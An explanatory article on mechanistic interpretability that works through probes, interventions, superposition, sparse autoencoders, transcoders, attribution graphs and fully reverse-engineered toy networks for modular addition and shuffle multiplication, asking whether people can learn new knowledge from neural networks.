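# Learning from AI systems by reverse-engineering them, and the limits of understanding neural networks

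## What would it mean to learn from a neural network by looking inside it?

Neural networks are the computer programs behind most AI today, including chatbots, image recognisers and the systems that beat the best human players at chess and Go. Some can do things that no person can, such as predicting the shape a protein folds into from its chemical sequence. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Much of this research aims to make AI safer, but some researchers also hope that if a network has learned facts or strategies that people don't know, people could learn them too by understanding how the network works.

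### How a network comes to work without anyone writing the rules

A network consists of simple units, its neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. In symbols, a neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

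where the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is one more adjustable number, an offset. (Many networks use some variant of this formula.) The first layer receives the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer delivers the answer. Once training is over the weights stay put. The outputs $a$, which researchers call activations, change with every new input.

The weights start out random. To train an image classifier, a program feeds in a photograph with a known label, compares the network's answer with the label, and scores the error. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After millions of rounds, the answers are mostly right. A chess network can learn without human examples by playing against itself, using the results of the games in place of labels.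 Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring rule, but they never write down what a car looks like or when to sacrifice a bishop.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software. He borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a chatbot picks one word over another, nobody can point to the line of code responsible.

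The makers can still print out every weight and record every activation, but a weight means very little by itself. A weight of 2 between neuron 4,117 in one layer and neuron 903 in the next means only that activity in the first pushes up activity in the second. To learn more, a reader would have to know what the two neurons respond to, and a large network has billions of such connections. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

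### A car detector

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a neuron in one of its later layers that responds to cars. The neuron takes input from wheel and window detectors in earlier layers, and it fires when windows appear in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part.

Some made-up numbers show how weights can do this. Suppose the neuron computes

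$$a = \max(0,\; 2 \times \text{windows above} + 2 \times \text{wheels below} - 3)$$

where each detector puts out 1 if its object is there and 0 if not. A car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. A house has windows but no wheels, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the output is 0. A bicycle fails in the same way. The weights amount to a rule, "windows above and wheels below", that no programmer wrote.

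"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally. A circuit is a connected part of the network, made up of features and the weights that join them, that carries out one identifiable computation. Language models also have circuits. Amodei reports that when a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

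A feature can involve several neurons. In the next layer of InceptionV1, for example, the car feature is spread across neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions, which are combinations of neurons in specific proportions.

They also disagree somewhat about what counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for representations that correspond to a concept people can interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, whether or not they match anything in human thought. Anyone who wants to learn something new from a network needs the wider definition, because the narrower one leaves out whatever people have no concept for yet.

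Mechanistic interpretability is the search for explanations like the one for the car neuron. Bereska and Gavves compare it to psychology's shift from behaviourism, which studied only outward behaviour, to neuroscience, which studies what happens inside the brain. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets that person predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The toy version of the car neuron meets this standard. We can predict that setting the wheel weight to zero should stop the neuron from responding to a car, because 2 − 3 is below zero.

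### Copying, asking and reading

Someone who suspects that an AI has something to teach can copy what it does, ask it to explain, or read its internals.

Copying a network's output takes the least effort, and often it is enough. A chemist who needs the shape of one protein can just use the prediction. But copying doesn't supply the rule behind the output. Amodei complains that predictions from models of DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand, and so give them little biological insight. Move 37 in Go is a famous example of the same problem. The program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it turned the game, though commentators found it very strange. Any player can copy the move in the same position, but Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, observes that players still don't quite know how to generalise it, even if they can perhaps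 explain it in retrospect with pages of detail.

Many networks can't be asked to explain their answers, because they output only chess moves or protein shapes. Language models can give fluent explanations, but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a separate computation that runs after the answer has been produced. That later computation may never access whatever produced the answer, and may simply build a plausible story from the answer itself. If an experimenter plants a cue that is known to change the answer, and the explanation omits it, the transcript can't show whether the explaining computation never used the cue or used it without naming it.

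The evidence on whether models can report on their own internals is mixed. Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models can report on themselves accurately but do so inconsistently, and notes that they can also misdescribe how they do calculations. In one of Lindsey's experiments, researchers added a pattern representing a concept directly to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models sometimes noticed the tampering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a control that pushed models towards a concept only through the wording of the prompt, leaving the activations untouched. Four openly available models still frequently reported tampering, which suggests that their reports are a response to anything unusual, not specifically to internal changes. Singh and colleagues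 had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so the control doesn't refute the original result, but it does make a model's account of itself hard to rely on as a source of knowledge.

Reading a network's internals avoids both problems in principle, because it works on networks that have no language and doesn't depend on self-report. Sharkey and colleagues describe a version of this called microscope AI, in which scientists train a network on a data set and then study what it learned. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, and the experiments are slow and complicated.

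### What people know and what the machine knows

In a keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, interpretability researcher Been Kim used two overlapping circles to show what people could learn from machines, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). One circle, H, contains everything humans have a representation for, and the other, M, contains everything machines have a representation for. Kim put move 37 in the part of M outside H. Schut and colleagues used the same picture in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), their study of DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Machine-unique knowledge is M minus H, or what a model has and people do not.

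Saying that a network "has knowledge" means only that its weights carry information that improves its outputs, and implies nothing about awareness.

People may still be able to learn a concept they don't yet have. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, for an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and can only grow over time. English has no word for it, but foreigners can learn the idea once they have had a good deal of Korean culture explained to them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, similarly propose coining new words for the machine concepts people need to learn.

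*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint about how much of M lies outside H. It tested how well the layers of a grandmaster-strength chess network encode human concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. We would expect this drop if the deeper layers held machine-unique knowledge, but low accuracy shows only that the human concepts are harder to read there, not that something better has replaced them.

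The boundary of H is also unclear. Kim asks whose knowledge should count as the human frontier, given that even good doctors disagree, and how anyone would verify that a person had learned something superhuman. Chess is easier than medicine because it has clear wins and losses, and ratings that identify the best players.

### Four conditions

For a person to learn something about the world by reading a network's internals, four things have to hold:

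1. The network holds the knowledge.
2. The tools recover it.
3. A person can grasp it.
4. It is true of the world.

All four conditions must hold, and that can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41% ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$).

The chain seems to have held in at least one case, though the discovery was much smaller than a new law of biology. In the early layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that puzzled them at first but turned out to respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail and the other only smooth, gradual change. When a camera focuses on an object, the background blurs, so a border between sharp and blurry areas often marks the object's edge. The researchers had not anticipated this feature, and they describe it as "perhaps" a small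 success in learning a better abstraction from a model.

Larger claims can fail much earlier, first of all because the network may not hold the knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if an AI outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people don't know. That is a sensible presumption, but good performance can have other sources. Kim points out that AlphaZero combines a network with a procedure that searches ahead through possible moves. Some of its best moves may owe more to the search than to any idea in the network's weights. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite models that predicted the paths of planets accurately, although tests of their internals found no Newtonian mechanics.

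Tools for looking inside a network can fail without anyone noticing. For years researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. In 2018 Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. The new maps were virtually indistinguishable from the old ones, although the network now produced nonsense. The maps had looked plausible but had little to do with what the network had learned.

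There is limited evidence on whether people can understand what the tools recover. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural human description. They add that most research has focused on concepts people readily understand, so nobody has a good estimate of how common the less understandable ones are. Bereska and Gavves think features may become less intuitive to people as models surpass human abilities.

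The remaining question is whether what the network learned is true of the world. Posner and colleagues object that interpretability research is about interpreting the model and not the world. Sharkey and colleagues mention a case that shows why this matters, in which some image classifiers identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The network holds this pattern, researchers have recovered it, and it is easy to understand, but it is a pattern in photographs of fish and is useless for learning about fish themselves. Finding the mistake requires looking at fish that nobody is holding, because further study of the network's internals would only confirm that it relies on fingers.

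## How do researchers take a trained network apart?

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to find out what a trained network has learned. Researchers can pick a concept they already have, such as verb tense, and search the network for it. Or they can reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guesses. Searching for a known concept is simpler, but reverse engineering is more likely to turn up something nobody thought to look for.

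### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. To find out whether a language model registers tense, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through it, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and labels each sentence "past" or "present". A typical probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, $w$ and $b$, and leaves the language model alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense.

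A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several gaps between what researchers observe in a network and what they conclude about its mechanism. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) compared models whose task required a linguistic property, such as tense or whether the subject was plural, with models whose task did not. The probes did about equally well on both. So if a probe finds a human concept inside a chess network, we know that the concept is recoverable from the activations, but not yet that it affects the moves.

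### Interventions

Researchers test whether a network uses something by changing that thing and watching the output. Most of this work is on language models, which predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which can be a fragment of a word). In the usual design, the transformer, the model keeps a list of running totals for each word, and every layer adds to them. Attention layers bring in information from earlier words through several units, called attention heads, that work in parallel. Layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, then process each word's numbers separately. The model uses the final totals to score every possible next word, with higher scores for more probable words.

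The crudest intervention is to remove a part by setting its output to zero. Because the model rescales the running totals before it computes the scores, this can magnify the contributions of all the other parts. Many researchers instead copy in the activations that the same part produced on a different text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version that replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa, copied selected activations from that run into the original one, and measured how far the predictions moved towards those for the second version. If copying a few numbers changes the answer, those numbers carry information about the name.

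The effect of removing a component is harder to interpret than it looks, because the rest of the network can compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts must have made up the remaining 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in models of many sizes, though it was incomplete and varied a lot from one word to the next. Sometimes the other parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

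In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. When they disabled a middle layer, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost score. The recovery came partly from a later attention layer, whose contribution grew, and partly from MLP layers that normally lower the leading word's score but lowered it less once the attention layer was disabled. Rescaling also contributes, and Rushing and Nanda estimated that it may account for 30% of the repair they measured.

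If removing a part barely changes the score, the score alone can't show whether the part was useless or had a backup. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, since an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. They advise researchers to say which operation they think a part performs, then predict what else in the network should change when they disturb it and what should stay the same. McGrath and colleagues could tell a backup from a later layer that simply suppressed the output less only because they measured every later layer's contribution before and after the removal.

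### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part. Single neurons, the obvious choice, are a problem because many respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, for example, some dog neurons also carry part of the car feature. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation called superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons.

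Suppose that a network must store three features using only two internal numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between each pair:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When several features are active, the network stores the sum of their directions. Each of the two numbers depends on more than one feature. The second, for example, goes up when feature 2 is active and down when feature 3 is.

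The network reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the stored numbers with that feature's direction: it multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. A rectifier, the $\max(0, \cdot)$ in the formula for a neuron, then turns every negative result into 0.

| Active features | Inner products with $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | Readings after the rectifier |
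|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the rectifier removes the interference and the readings are correct. With two active, each one's reading is half its correct value, and with all three active they cancel out. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the network computes $x' = \max(0,\ W^\top W x + b)$, where $x$ lists how active each feature is, the columns of $W$ are the three directions, and $b$ is zero in this example.

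Storing the extra feature causes few errors if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only about 0.7% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues tested small networks that had to represent five features with two numbers. When all the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

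Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One difference is that real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that much of the interference reinforces the right answer. If so, the features in a real model may not be spread as far apart as they are in the triangle.

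### Sparse autoencoders

If a network's activations are sums of a few directions from a much larger set, researchers need a way to find that set. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to do this. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$c = \max(0,\ Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c$$

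The first formula is the encoder. Each row of $M$ is one direction in a dictionary of features, and $c$ records how active each feature is. The second formula rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their activity. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the activations. Without it, the autoencoder could minimize the loss by leaving every feature off. The second term adds up all the activity in $c$ and multiplies it by $\alpha$, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input with few features.

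The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both perfectly reconstruct the activations for feature 1. The penalty is $\alpha$ for the first code and $4\alpha$ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature. The penalty also lowers the measured strengths a little. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a single feature has a true strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the code puts it at 0.9. A larger $\alpha$ gives simpler descriptions but worse reconstructions, so researchers have to choose a balance.

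The dictionary's features come without labels, so Cunningham and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write a description of each feature from texts that activated it. They then tested how well a model could use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and scored each feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary, which included one for legal terms and one for words beginning with "w", scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, the dictionary's features scored well above the network's own units, except in the final layer, where they scored only slightly higher.

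Researchers can also check a feature's label by removing the feature. When Cunningham and colleagues removed one that responds to apostrophes, this mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

Scoring features by their descriptions can hide machine-unique knowledge. A feature that captures something real but for which people have no concept will probably score badly, and so will a feature that is just noise. Interventions can help separate the two because they don't require a description.

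### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features that are active at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how one feature gives rise to another. Thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold, may lie between two sets of features, so an earlier feature's effect on a later one changes from text to text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this problem with a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input rather than to rebuild its own input. The loss has the same two parts, with the error now measured against the real layer's output. A good transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer. Transcoders can be large, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used ones with 163,840 features each.

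Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction $e$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction $d$, which it adds to the running totals when it is active. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same word is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is how active the earlier feature is on this input, and the inner product is a fixed connection strength. If the feature's activity is 3 and the connection strength is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the later feature's input. The connection strengths can be informative by themselves. Dunefsky and colleagues looked up which tokens connect most strongly to one feature in the small language model GPT-2, and found *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. They concluded that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder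 features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to whole models. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on. From these they built attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another on the way to one particular output. The procedure for a single prompt goes roughly like this:

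1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts.
2. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt, as separate error terms, and keep the attention patterns and the rescaling as they were in the original run. The output now matches exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
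4. Discard the minor contributors. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, then change some of them in the original model to see whether the rest respond as the graph predicts.

To match the original model's output exactly, the replacement relies on error terms, which are unexplained, and on fixed attention patterns. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph can show which information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. The replacement could also reach the same answer by a different mechanism, so the final check uses the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models,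 and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since presented replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations.

A graph of this kind can help with another gap that Hu and colleagues describe, between knowing what each part does and knowing how the parts depend on one another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked their model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one group of features represented Jordan and another represented the idea of a sport, and both raised the score for "basketball". The groups could have worked in a chain, with one driving the other, or in parallel. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a much smaller effect on the other group. In a chain, suppressing the earlier group should also have weakened the later one, so the result supports parallel paths.

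### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders are substitutes for parts of a network, and some of their features may reflect the substitute more than the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, and that the others vary more from one training run to the next. Hu and colleagues recommend treating any choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test.

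Another option is to divide up the weights, since they are what the network computes with. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each table of weights $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v$, and produces output in one direction, $u$. For example, the triangle's $W$ has three columns, one for each feature, and the network needs a column only when that feature is active. The right pieces are therefore the three separate columns. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested an earlier version of the method on this kind of toy network because the correct answer is known in advance.

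In a real model nobody knows the correct way to divide the weights into pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet several requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The strictest requirement is that the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Testing every combination would take far too long, so an adversarial optimiser searches for the one that changes the output most.

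Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They got about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The account is still rough, since a model that keeps only the pieces marked as important performs about as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

One example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how an explanation can look complete when it isn't. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. The researchers first looked for a small set of the model's pieces that could produce "her" with all the others switched off. Six were enough, and with only those six active, the probability rose to 0.895. The six form two neat paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other linking the verb "lost" to a pronoun.

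Then the adversary switched some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces back on, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues required the explanation to withstand such attacks, it grew to 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could bring the probability down to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress the other pathways that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation should have to survive every possible attack, but they suspect that much published work on circuits has the same weakness as their six-piece version, because researchers have usually looked for parts that are sufficient on their own without testing them against an adversary.

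## Has any network been fully explained, and what did the explanation teach?

A complete explanation should be easiest for a network so small that researchers can inspect every weight and try every input. Since 2023 several groups have reverse-engineered such networks, mostly ones trained on arithmetic or similar puzzles. They found recognisable algorithms, and a few of the explanations are nearly complete. But two groups reached different conclusions about the same kind of network, and a third, which uses a stricter standard, has not yet explained a network with more than 32 weights.

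### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

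By then the network had something better than a list of answers. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed its method as follows:

1. Place each input number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point with coordinates $\cos(2\pi ka/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/113)$. The frequency $k$ sets the step size, so with $k = 14$, adding 1 to $a$ moves the point 14/113 of the way round. The network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
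2. On each circle, combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into the point for $a+b$, using school trigonometry such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. Score every possible answer $c$ by how well its point matches, and add up the results from all the circles:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets 1 from every circle. A wrong answer may get close to 1 from one circle, but is unlikely to do so from all of them.

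The same method can be worked by hand modulo 7. If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, their sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

| Frequencies used | c = 1 (correct) | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. With two frequencies the scores are 2 and 0.40, and with three they are 3 and −0.5. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 0.998. If the network's five frequencies all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

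Several tests supported this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To check whether the other 5% reflected a missing piece of the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The network's error, or loss, fell by about 80%, so the unexplained part was mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

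The explanation also showed that the network had learned most of its method before grokking, the sudden jump in its accuracy on new pairs. The researchers went back to earlier snapshots of the network and measured how much each one relied on the five frequencies. The circles had developed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

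### Missing steps and other methods

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they never showed how the MLP layer carries out step 2. Its neurons can only add weighted inputs and cut off negative totals, so it isn't obvious how they multiply cosines. According to the paper, the neurons jointly perform numerical integration. Each contributes a wave with a different shift, and the sum of the waves approximates the required result, much as the total area of thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

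*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks much like Nanda's often use a different method, which it calls the Pizza algorithm. The network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 5 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 4. The numbers 4 and 4 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in exactly the opposite direction. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint somewhere on this line through the centre, so a network can divide the circle into slices and read the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

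*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one scheme, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which a few remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Because 113 is prime, the problem can't be split into smaller remainders in this way, so the networks use approximate sets.

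### Two explanations of networks that multiply shuffles

Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some third shuffle, and a network can learn to predict the third from the first two. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group, and they call combining two of them "multiplication". Addition modulo 113 is another example of a group.

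In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two shuffles' matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives twice the cosine in Nanda's formula, so the circle method is a special case.

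The evidence looked good. The network's internal codes for the 120 shuffles could have varied in 120 independent ways, but they varied in only 17. That is exactly the number needed for two kinds of matrix, one with 16 entries and one with a single entry that records whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the network's scores with those predicted from the two kinds, the loss fell by 70%.

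Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the odd-or-even part. The typical neuron seemed to detect where one card ends up.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the card that starts in place 5 finishes in place 1. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if it moves that card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the card it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. For example, if the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the contributions are −2 and 2, which add up to zero. The total is zero exactly when the two places match. The neuron fires when the total is positive, which shows that the card finishes somewhere else, and a partner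 neuron with the signs reversed fires when the total is negative. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of starting and finishing place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

The two accounts can fit the same outputs because they predict much the same scores. With the 16-entry matrices, the comparison score is the number of cards that the candidate and the true answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4 and its best rivals score 2, because two different orders of five cards can't agree on exactly four. Counting successful card checks gives the same ranking.

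Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' contributions left accuracy at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the contributions add up to zero, while reversing only one lowered it to 0%. They also replaced the rectifier with a function that turns −4 into 4 instead of 0. This should help a neuron that checks for zero, and the loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They argued that the matrix account doesn't predict this.

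Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In their account, a network uses a set of points that every shuffle rearranges among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and has a neuron for every pair of points. This explained why Chughtai's networks learned one kind of 16-entry matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs only 5 points, and so 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

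Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. The card-checking explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. It gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and many of these turned out not to work as it described.

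A poor guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the calculation may be too pessimistic. But Stander's interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed, because Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using the card-checking method and got results in the same direction.

### When is an explanation finished?

The shuffle dispute suggests that matching the outputs and passing a few interventions isn't enough. An explanation should also include what each neuron contributes and how the contributions combine, in enough detail to predict the network's accuracy. Nanda's account described the algorithm almost completely, but it left out how the neurons perform multiplication.

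It also did not explain why training chose frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the choice as a kind of lottery that depends on the random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that each neuron settles on a single component in a family of tasks that includes modular addition, where each component is a frequency. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the neuron in a one-neuron network need not settle on a single frequency, so the result seems to depend on the setup. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the question of which components a network will end up with as an open problem.

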